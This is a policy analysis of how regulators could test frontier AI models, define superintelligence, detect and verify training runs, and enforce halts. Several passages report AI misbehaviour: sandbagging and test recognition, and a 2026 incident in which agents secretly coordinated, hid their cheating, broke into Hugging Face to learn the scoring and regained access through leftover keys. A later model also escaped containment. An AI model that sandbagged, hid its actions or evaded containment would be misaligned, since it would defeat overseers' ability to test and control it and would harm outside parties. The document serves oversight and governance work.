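An April checkpoint that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would almost always fail the full attack, and the company could report that the model can't carry it out. A June checkpoint at 98% per step would complete the attack more than a third of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities result from how researchers score them. A supervisor should therefore ask for the success rate at each step, which would reveal the improvement weeks earlier.

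A 0.5% success rate per attempt isn't reassuring either, because the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or more than 99%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes and defenders may notice the early failures. Still, a test that allows ten attempts is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with thousands.

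#### Tests that need people

It is harder to measure how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon than to measure how well it hacks. Researchers compare people who use the model with similar people who have only the internet. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, participants using Claude Opus 4 scored an average of 63% on plans for acquiring such a weapon, against 25% for those without it. The company applied stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, but no law specified how large a difference would require them.

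The FRONTIER Act would complicate such a trial because it counts help with a weapon only if that help isn't publicly available, and excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form outside AI models. Testers would have to check whether each important part of the answer was already available in a source such as a textbook. A developer couldn't defend its model by citing a competitor's model that gives the same answer. This is sensible, because otherwise the developers of two dangerous models could each use the other's model as a defense.

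#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though it was less reliable than people. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to behave selectively, but doesn't mean that it will cheat.

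In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on others, a practice called sandbagging. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the experiment doesn't show that models have a motive to sandbag. A developer could also train a model to hide an ability from inspectors. The July incident is more worrying evidence about motive. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

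Further training can recover a hidden ability. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only when given a password, then tried to get the full performance without it. Training on a few high-quality answers was often enough. These models were built for the experiment, and it might be harder to recover the abilities of a capable model that actively resisted. The method also requires access to the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune a copy, so a supervisor who could only ask the model questions would miss much of what it could do.

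Early checkpoints may be useful because they are probably less able to recognise tests. If a model's hacking score rises for six weeks and then drops while its programming keeps improving, the supervisor should suspect the model of sandbagging rather than assume the danger has passed.

### When is a system superintelligent?

A capability definition also needs a standard to compare results against. The Sanders–Casar bill bans artificial superintelligence outright, and its sponsors changed the standard within three weeks.

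The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026. The summary by Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, including systems that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the version they introduced on 23 September requires a system to exceed human performance. Stan adds that it must do so in most domains or tasks.

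Both versions leave open which humans to compare the system with. Suppose the new department tests a model on 100 kinds of mental work:

| Compared with | Model does better | Model does equally well | "Match or exceed" in most? | "Exceed" in most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 80 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| A typical professional in that field | 45 | 15 | Yes | No |
| The world's best expert | 10 | 5 | No | No |

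The change in wording changes the outcome only in the middle row. In the other rows, the choice of humans and tasks matters more. If the department listed 30 kinds of programming and only two kinds of teaching, a good programming model could reach "most" much more easily.

Axios reported that, on the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI's president said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). People use that term loosely, often for AI that equals human reasoning, and in that sense Astra could have met the bill's early definition. OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A model that met that standard would also come very close to meeting the definition in the bill as introduced.

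The best systems of late 2026 would probably satisfy the early wording if they are compared with an average adult, and arguably if they are compared with a professional. They are better than almost everyone at mathematics and programming and know far more than any one person, but they are less reliable at interpreting images and carrying out long projects alone. Under the introduced wording, a prosecutor would have to compare them with average adults to make a reasonable case that they are covered. The sponsors were right to drop "match", because a ban on superintelligence that also covers human-level systems is much broader than its name suggests. But they should also have specified the comparison group, since that choice could determine whether someone goes to prison.

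The introduced bill has a separate definition that doesn't depend on human performance and covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that capability directly, so officials would have to test for narrower abilities, such as breaking into networks, persuading people and copying weights to other computers, and then judge whether those abilities together would be enough. Careful experts could disagree about the same results.

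Hawley's bill defines superintelligence more narrowly. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. This definition is still vague, but the vagueness does less harm because building a system that meets it would not be a crime. The Energy Department would use the definition when reporting to Congress on how close AI systems had come to superintelligence.

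#### Warning signs that a test could measure

The "precursor characteristics" in the Sanders–Casar bill could apply to a system earlier than the definition of superintelligence would, since a model can have one dangerous ability long before it surpasses people in general ability. As Roll Call describes them, though, the characteristics include no threshold for how strong each ability must be.

A rule that a supervisor could apply would specify a task, the tools and time available, and a success rate. For example, it could cover any model that breaks into at least one in ten of a set of well-defended practice networks without human help, when allowed 100 attempts at each. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is. Developers might train their models to fail the test, so the supervisor should publish the type of task and the standard but keep the networks secret.

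Any published standard will become outdated, perhaps within months. Congress could therefore specify in the statute only the kinds of ability that make a system covered, and leave the details to the supervisor's rules.

### Compute first, then ability

A compute threshold is suited to deciding which developers must give notice, keep records and allow tests. These duties cost a developer little, so it does no great harm if the threshold covers 30 models and 28 turn out to be harmless. Halting all 30 would be very expensive. A capability finding is better grounds for a halt because it concerns the actual model, but a supervisor can't make one about a run it has never tested.

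The law could therefore require notice when a company plans to exceed a compute threshold, followed by tests at set points and a halt if the results are bad enough. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close, because a model must exceed 10^26 operations before the commerce secretary can halt it for an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill makes compute a requirement for the halt as well as a trigger for scrutiny, so the secretary could not halt a distilled model at 5 × 10^24 operations, even though it could be just as dangerous. The EU's approach is better on this point because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

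Anthropic's 2023 safety policy called for testing a model whenever its effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Suppose the company in the example first tested at 10^25 operations, on day 3. Ignoring improvements in algorithms, the next tests would fall on about day 12 and day 46, leaving nearly five weeks without a test when the model is at its most capable so far. Adding a test every two weeks would close most of the gap. Reinforcement learning with tools may need more frequent tests, because it can change a model's abilities with little extra compute.

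The supervisor also needs to be able to act before a model reaches the forbidden level. If a model's success rate on each step of an attack is rising by two percentage points a week and the next test is two weeks away, a supervisor that waits for the model to pass that level will find out too late. It could instead order a halt when the model has reached the level or will probably reach it before the next test. A temporary halt only postpones the work, and the developer could get it lifted by showing that the forecast was wrong. A developer's objection to being punished for a forecast would therefore be fair if the penalty were a prison sentence, but not if it were a temporary halt.

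Supporters of an outright ban would reply that this relies too much on tests that a sufficiently capable model could defeat, and they have a point about the most capable models. If inspectors found signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and couldn't recover the model's full performance, a low score would be meaningless. The law should then let the supervisor halt the run because it can't judge the model. Bank supervisors have a similar power when a bank's records are unusable.

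In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested covering companies according to how much they spend on AI research and development instead. Everything such a company trained would then be open to inspection, including small distilled models and short periods of reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act already bases some duties partly on spending. To count as "large", a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years and must also have earned more than $50 million. A rich laboratory that sells nothing would therefore avoid the duty to publish a safety framework, even if it was training the most powerful model in the world.

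A spending threshold would be a useful addition to the compute threshold if Congress removed the revenue requirement. It wouldn't be a substitute, because a new company might put most of its money into a single run before it had a three-year record. A law could cover developers that exceed either threshold and still let the supervisor designate others. This assumes that developers report their plans honestly, or that the supervisor can find unreported runs.

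## How would a supervisor find a run and check what it is?

The compute thresholds now in law depend on figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check those figures or discover unreported runs. To do both, a supervisor would have to find the chips, work out which groups of chips could support a large run, determine whether they are being used for training, and confirm that the run is the one the developer declared.

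Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew up one of the most detailed plans for this, with rival governments in mind. In their framework an inspector has to establish four things:

- The developer really did the work it declared.
- That work follows the rules.
- Nobody used the known data centres for anything large without declaring it.
- There are no hidden data centres.

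Someone trying to cheat would choose whichever of these four is hardest to check, so strong checks on three achieve little if the fourth is poorly checked. The plan therefore relies on six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The plan covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, so it does not affect most universities and small companies.

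### Where are the chips?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. A hidden data centre can be hard to spot, and several smaller sites can work together on one run. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a registry could record each chip as it leaves the factory, then every sale and move until it is destroyed.

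Inspectors could look for missing chips by checking a random sample instead of counting every chip. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at a site but has secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Owners would have to declare their chips, and the supervisor could compare these declarations with Nvidia's sales records. The declarations would never match the records perfectly, because some chips will have changed hands several times since Nvidia sold them.

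A chip could also help prove its location. Servers in known places would send it a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. Owners might prefer this to an inspector's visit because it reveals only a rough location. But the method works only if nobody can extract the key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

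### Which clusters are big enough?

Most owners of AI chips have far too few for a frontier run. With chips like those in the earlier example, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days, one of 16,000 in about six months, and one of 5,000 in 19 months. A supervisor enforcing the FRONTIER Act's threshold could reasonably ignore an isolated cluster of 5,000 chips, but not if the threshold were 10^25, which the same cluster would reach in 58 days. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of this size could combine their work, so inspectors facing a determined government might have to monitor fairly small ones.

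Cloud companies already have much of the information a supervisor needs, because they use it to bill customers. Their records show which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how fast the connections between them were. They could also check a customer's identity, its owners and what it wants the chips for, as banks do when somebody opens an account. Biden's 2023 order called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

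Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. For the example run, a warning at 10% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold would come after about 7 million chip-hours, on the third day. But each cloud company sees only its own customers, so the supervisor would have to combine their records. A developer that owns its data centres gets no cloud bill, so it would have to supply its own records.

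A large run is also hard to hide from the electricity company. If each of the 100,000 chips needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site uses 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Ansari notes that BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. The example run would use more than 900 times as much each day.

High power use shows that a site is doing a lot of computing, but a weather-forecasting centre can have a similar electricity bill. Satellites can photograph large buildings and detect their heat, but they can't detect what the chips are calculating. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement that inspectors can use to choose which buildings to visit.

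Inspections require no new technology. Inspectors could count the chips, compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, and install cameras to show whether anyone later removes equipment. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such visits immediately, provided inspectors have the right to enter.

### Training or inference?

Once a supervisor knows that a cluster is large enough, it has to find out whether the chips are training a model or only running one. Training takes about three times as much computation for each piece of text as running a model, because the software also has to adjust the weights. When thousands of chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use tends to rise and fall about once a second. Power use usually has no such rhythm when chips are only running a model, because requests arrive at irregular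 times.

Four experiments in 2026 tried to detect these differences. AI chips already report their own power use, temperature, memory use and similar readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, and taught a classifier to recognise training. It was right 98.2% of the time. But the readings pass through software the data centre's operator controls, so an inspector can't rely on them unless the chips protect them from tampering.

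In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping their own sensor around a chip's power cables. Their classifier could usually identify a workload as training, inference or other computing from five seconds of readings, even for AI models it had not been trained on. But somebody has to install such sensors in the data centre and probably stay to watch over them.

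Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar sensor to check whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared. Inspectors first record the sensor's readings while the chip does that work, and the monitor then flags any readings that look different, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. When training began in the middle of declared work, the alarm typically came three seconds later.

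The recordings are the weak point of this method. If they contain anything besides the declared work, the monitor may treat the extra work as normal and never raise an alarm, so inspectors have to supervise the recording. They should also record on several days, because in one check, a monitor using recordings from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

Attaching a sensor to every chip in a large data centre would be a huge job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, instead looked for the rhythm of training in the power supply of a whole data centre. They found that an ordinary meter taking two readings a second could be enough, but they used simulated data because they had no measurements from a real site.

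| Experiment | What it measures | Tested on | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings built into the chip | Up to eight chips at once | Caught 98.9% of training; 3.06% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | One chip, 17 models | Sorted 97% of recordings correctly |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with declared work | One chip, one small model | Caught at least 99.9% of training; false alarms of 0.6% during text generation and 0.1% when idle |
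| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of a whole site | Simulated data | Caught at least 96% of training; 1% false alarms per five-minute reading |

Some of these results are much worse when the operator tries to disguise the training. In the hardest test by Rahman and Tajdari, the operator had studied an earlier version of the classifier, and a new version caught only 43% to 87% of the disguised work. Training spread over several chips was easier to recognise, with at least 99.6% caught, which is encouraging because every frontier run uses many chips. In the simulated data centre, the most effective disguise still failed in 87% of cases after a day of monitoring, and small training tests suggested it would nearly double the compute needed to produce the same model.

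Reinforcement learning may be harder to classify than the experiments suggest, because they mostly used ordinary training and fine-tuning, in which the software updates the weights at regular intervals. Much of a reinforcement learning run is inference, and some of its chips may do only inference. A supervisor that looked only for regular weight updates might miss the stage at which a model learns to use tools.

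Where a company says it will use a site only to serve customers, a supervisor may not need to recognise training. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting the chips in small groups, for example of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text can still pass in and out easily, but the groups can't exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model together efficiently.

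### How many alarms would be false?

An accurate classifier can still raise mostly false alarms if the runs it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a country has 1,000 large clusters, of which 10 are training covered systems. A supervisor takes one 30-second recording at each cluster and uses a classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's error rates. The classifier correctly flags about 10 clusters (98.9% of 10) and wrongly flags about 30 (3.06% of the other 990), so only about a quarter of the alarms are right.

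The share would probably be even lower in practice, because many of the 990 would be training smaller models. That is legal, and the classifier can't distinguish those runs from covered ones.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse unless the supervisor combines the readings. There are 2,880 half-minutes in a day, so with a 3.06% error rate a single innocent cluster would set off about 88 false alarms daily. The software in the power-meter study does this by adding up the evidence from successive five-minute readings and raising an alarm only when the total becomes very unlikely for an innocent site. The researchers set the chance of ever accusing such a site at 0.1%, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

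| | Clusters | Flagged by one 30-second recording | Flagged by a day of combined power readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a covered system | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Doing something else | 990 | 30 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | | 25% | 91% |

The last column assumes that nobody disguises the training and that real data centres behave like simulated ones. Some innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents, may also have a steady rhythm. Watching such a site for longer wouldn't help, because it would look like a training run every time. The supervisor would need a list of these sites and another way to check them.

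Whether 30 false alarms are too many depends on what the supervisor does after each one. Asking 40 companies for their logs would take a small team a few days, but stopping a 100,000-chip cluster for one day wastes $6 million at the rental price used earlier. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions and perhaps a visit. A supervisor should treat alarms the same way and order a halt only after learning what the chips are doing.

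### Is it the run the developer declared?

If a company admits that it is training, the supervisor still has to check its description of the run, and can do so by repeating part of the training. The company hands over its code, data and the checkpoints it saved during the run. Inspectors choose a checkpoint at random, train from there with the declared data, and see whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. The match won't be exact because large numbers of chips rarely do their arithmetic in the same order twice.

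Suppose the example run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and the company lied about 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 50 intervals chosen at random, they have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one that is false. This would take about 5% of the original compute, or $9 million for a run of 10^26 operations. That is a lot for a regulator but not for the company, which could pay it as a fee. Baker and colleagues caution that somebody might still invent a training history that passes, so inspectors would also need to test the code and data.

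A successful repeat shows that the declared work happened, but the company may have done something else with the rest of its chips. To rule that out, the supervisor can compare the chip-hours available with those the declared work used. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the declared training and customer service account for 65 million, the missing 7 million would be enough for a run of about 10^25 operations, though far short of 10^26. The company might say that those chips were idle or broken, and the power readings would help the supervisor judge whether that is plausible.

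Power readings are much worse for measuring the size of a run than for detecting one, because the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the data and the voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work would be consistent with a given power reading. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the machine could do at full speed with the declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100% because some types of arithmetic are faster than the declared one. With extra access, including the right to repeat the declared work, they reduced the figure to 5.9%.

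At full speed, the 100,000 chips in the example could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year. A check based on power could miss 5.9% of those operations, or nearly 2 × 10^26, which is enough for a covered run under any of the bills. This is another reason to require the developer's logs.

#### Watching the data and the chips themselves

Inspectors could also install devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with what the declared work should produce. They would learn far more from such a device than from a power meter. But the fastest connections are often built into the same package as the chips, so the strongest versions of these devices would require new hardware. The data must also be unencrypted, or the inspectors must have the key.

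The most direct evidence would come from the chips. A chip could start only with approved software and keep a signed record of what it runs, so that nobody could alter the record unnoticed. It could also count operations, so the supervisor would not have to guess at utilisation. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 chips already contain such counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by a dishonest owner.

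Existing chips are insecure enough to make this a long-term project. Baker and colleagues cite 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technology for processors. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, not counting the lost work.

#### Asking the people who work there

Employees can tell a supervisor about things that sensors cannot detect, such as why the company started a run and whether managers ignored a bad test result. Large projects are also hard to keep secret because they involve so many people. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's report on Gemini names 1,254, according to a count by Baker and colleagues, and those lists leave out many builders and technicians.

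An engineer can't report a false declaration without knowing what the company declared. The plan would let employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a meeting doesn't single anybody out. Rewards and anonymous reporting would help too. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Employees will probably provide less evidence as AI systems do more of the research and companies need fewer people for each run.

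### What is ready?

The three frameworks broadly agree that records, visits and conversations are available now and that the more ambitious hardware is years away. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from usable today to speculative.

| Method | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | Ansari |
| Physical inspections | Could start immediately, with access | Scher and Thiergart |
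| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Little preparation needed | Baker and colleagues |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Ansari |
| Power monitoring | Usable now to find heavy computing; near-term to identify AI | Ansari |
| Classifiers for training | Usable now if the operator cooperates; near-term if not | Ansari |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
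| Devices that intercept data between chips | Need more research; strongest versions need new hardware | Baker and colleagues |
| Counters inside chips that resist tampering | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to spread | Ansari |

If a chip company started work on tamper-resistant counters in January 2027, the counters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. A supervisor created in 2027 can't wait that long. Ansari's rating for classifiers may now be slightly pessimistic, because it dates from April 2026, before the newest experiments. But getting from a good result on one chip to a working system in a data centre with 100,000 chips would still take a lot of work.

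### A known company is easier to check than a secretive state

Most of this research assumes a very difficult opponent. Baker and colleagues imagine a government whose chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and developers might all work together to deceive foreign inspectors. An inspector then can't trust the chips, the records or anything the staff say, and has to rely on independent physical evidence. Ansari points out that the methods a treaty would most need are also the least developed.

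A national supervisor starts with much better information, including which few companies train frontier models. Nvidia, a cloud company, an electricity supplier and a developer keep separate records of the same run, and they have no obvious reason to falsify them together. The supervisor can demand those records under threat of prosecution, question engineers and keep its own staff on site. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

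A supervisor hardly needs a classifier for runs that a company has declared, because the developer has already said that it is training and an inspector with access to the computers can check the logs. Classifiers and power meters would be more useful for finding a developer nobody expected, such as a new company or a foreign customer renting chips through several intermediaries.

A power meter would not have revealed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, though. The chips were running agents in a test, as OpenAI intended, and the danger lay in what those agents wrote and where they sent it. Even OpenAI, with complete access to its own systems, was slow to notice. So for the leading American companies, finding a run is easier than checking what it is doing. To do that, a supervisor would need live access to records of what the model does, and enough capable people or software to read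 them.

### Protecting trade secrets

Developers worry about giving a supervisor this much access. A copy of the weights is worth billions of dollars, and a supervisor that collected copies from every company would be an attractive target for spies. Baker and colleagues also warn that careless verification could concentrate information and power in whoever runs it.

Some methods reveal little confidential information. A power reading, for example, doesn't contain any weights, training data or customers' conversations. Repeating part of a run or testing a model is more intrusive because the inspectors' software has to use the model itself.

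One proposal for these cases is confidential computing, which uses security features inside a chip. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the supervisor supplies encrypted tests. The chip unlocks both only for a program that the two sides have approved, then signs the result. The supervisor can test the model without seeing its weights, and the developer can't train the model to pass the tests because it doesn't see them. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The method depends on the same kind of chip security that researchers have repeatedly broken.

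The alternative is a small, separate cluster that both sides guard. The supervisor provides the computers so it can trust the results, while the developer controls the room and checks everything that leaves it. The supervisor may need only a pass or fail result, so the developer can tightly limit how much data leaves. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per inspection, smuggling out a copy would take a million inspections.

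Strict limits on what information can leave the room make unexpected results harder to investigate. A fixed set of tests can't follow them up, and a human inspector who follows them up will remember what they saw. An AI inspector could follow them up and then have its memory erased, but the supervisor would be trusting one AI system to judge another.

A national supervisor can rely more on ordinary law to protect confidential information. Bank examiners read confidential files every day, and American federal employees who disclose trade secrets without permission can go to prison. For most purposes, the supervisor could test the model on the developer's computers, with its own staff present, and take away only the results. It would depend on the developer to provide the right model, but could check this by repeating a few intervals of the run that produced it.

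## Could a halt order take effect in time?

Six things have to happen for a halt order to work. Somebody notices a warning sign, the supervisor hears about it, officials decide to act, the order reaches the company, engineers stop the run, and somebody checks that it has stopped. No government is known to have ordered a halt to a training run, so nobody has timed the whole sequence. But OpenAI had to stop its own models several times in 2026, and those events give rough estimates of how long most of the steps take.

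### July 2026, day by day

The July break-in happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they used Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The dates come mainly from two OpenAI publications, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

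| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first note for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | An internal team, at about this time |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline | The security team, whose leaders don't grasp the importance of the messages |
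| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resume; agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access and announces a break-in on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI's security staff, after an alert |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face on the 20th, the public on the 21st |

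The attack was much faster than the response. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI played no part in stopping the attack. It died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut the agents out the next day.

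The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, could confirm what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the dates when its staff noticed what was happening come only from the company. Those dates are embarrassing to the company, so there is no obvious reason to doubt them.

### The slowest step

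OpenAI had its first clear warning about 54 days before the alert that led it to act, and another warning 22 days before that alert. At the time of the June warning, the responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They had much of the information they needed but decided that the activity wasn't serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

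By September, OpenAI was noticing problems much faster. On the 20th, a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

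A supervisor would also have to wait for the company's report. In July the public learned of the Hugging Face breach within two days of the decisive alert, but Australian authorities heard only in September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government health statistics site in June. TechRadar quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the breach.

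The last column below shows a hypothetical government order under fairly favourable conditions. The reporting time is the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit, and officials are assumed to need only a day to decide.

| Step | What happened in 2026 | Imagined government order |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 11 days from renewed internet access to the July alert; 15 minutes in September | 15 minutes |
| Report | 2 days to public disclosure in July; about three months in the Australian case | 72 hours |
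| Decision | 22 days between the June warning and the July alert | 24 hours |
| Order | No example for training | 1 hour |
| Execution | Two and a half hours in September, when the automatic shutdown failed | 35 seconds, with OpenAI's newer system |
| Confirmation | 10 days from the July alert until OpenAI shut down the last checkpoint it had found | Several days |

The run would stop after about four days, and the 35 seconds of execution would be roughly 0.01% of that time. Reporting takes longest in this example, but a legislature can shorten it by changing the deadline. In practice, the slowest step is recognising that a warning is serious enough to justify a halt, and a deadline doesn't help much with that. On 27 June, a 72-hour limit might never have started, because the staff didn't think they had an incident to report.

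A government order would therefore come too late to interrupt an attack that takes 13 hours, so the developer's own systems have to do that. An order is more useful against a danger that builds over weeks, or for keeping a run stopped when the company wants to restart it. In July, a supervisor who understood the June alert would have had 11 days to act before the agents reached the internet again.

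### What OpenAI's pauses involved

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each run before letting it resume. The two-week pause it announced on 18 August was narrower, covering reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

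The company also set a stricter rule for alerts. If monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the judgment of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. If the rule applied to the September escape, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

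The September pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it covered training, evaluating and running the most capable models with tools, and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI planned to start a fresh run rather than resume training the model that had escaped. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security improvements made after July had proved insufficient.

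These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop important work for a week or two without collapsing. They are weaker evidence about compulsory halts, because OpenAI chose what to stop and when to restart, and could protect the projects it cared about most.

### Stopping output is only the beginning

OpenAI's newer halt system, Control Room, tracks every research job in which a model produces output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. Monitoring software sends Control Room the identity of a job that should stop. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because this software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all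 requests until Control Room is working again.

Refusing to generate new output is a good way to stop an agent that is attacking another company, because the agent can't choose its next action without it. But this doesn't necessarily end the training job. In reinforcement learning, the training software could go on adjusting the weights for a while, using the model's earlier attempts. Pretraining hardly depends on new output, so refusing it would have little effect, and engineers would have to shut down the training software or the chips.

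Programs that an agent has already launched can also keep running. In July, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. Others left tripwires that sent information to the message board after the agents had finished. On 19 July, agents using a different model found security keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

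Securing the weights takes longest. OpenAI reported that it had locked down the research model's weights by 23 July, four days after the alert. It stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. It moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies it could find from their original locations.

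A halt order should therefore set separate deadlines for these tasks. A company with a system like Control Room could stop output within a minute and end the job within an hour, but might need several days to account for every checkpoint. An inspector would also need to look for leftover programs and accounts, because the model's scripts could keep running even after the company truthfully reported that the model had stopped.

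### Independent evaluators inside the company

Outsiders who already work inside a company don't have to wait for a report. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for what it calls embedded assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

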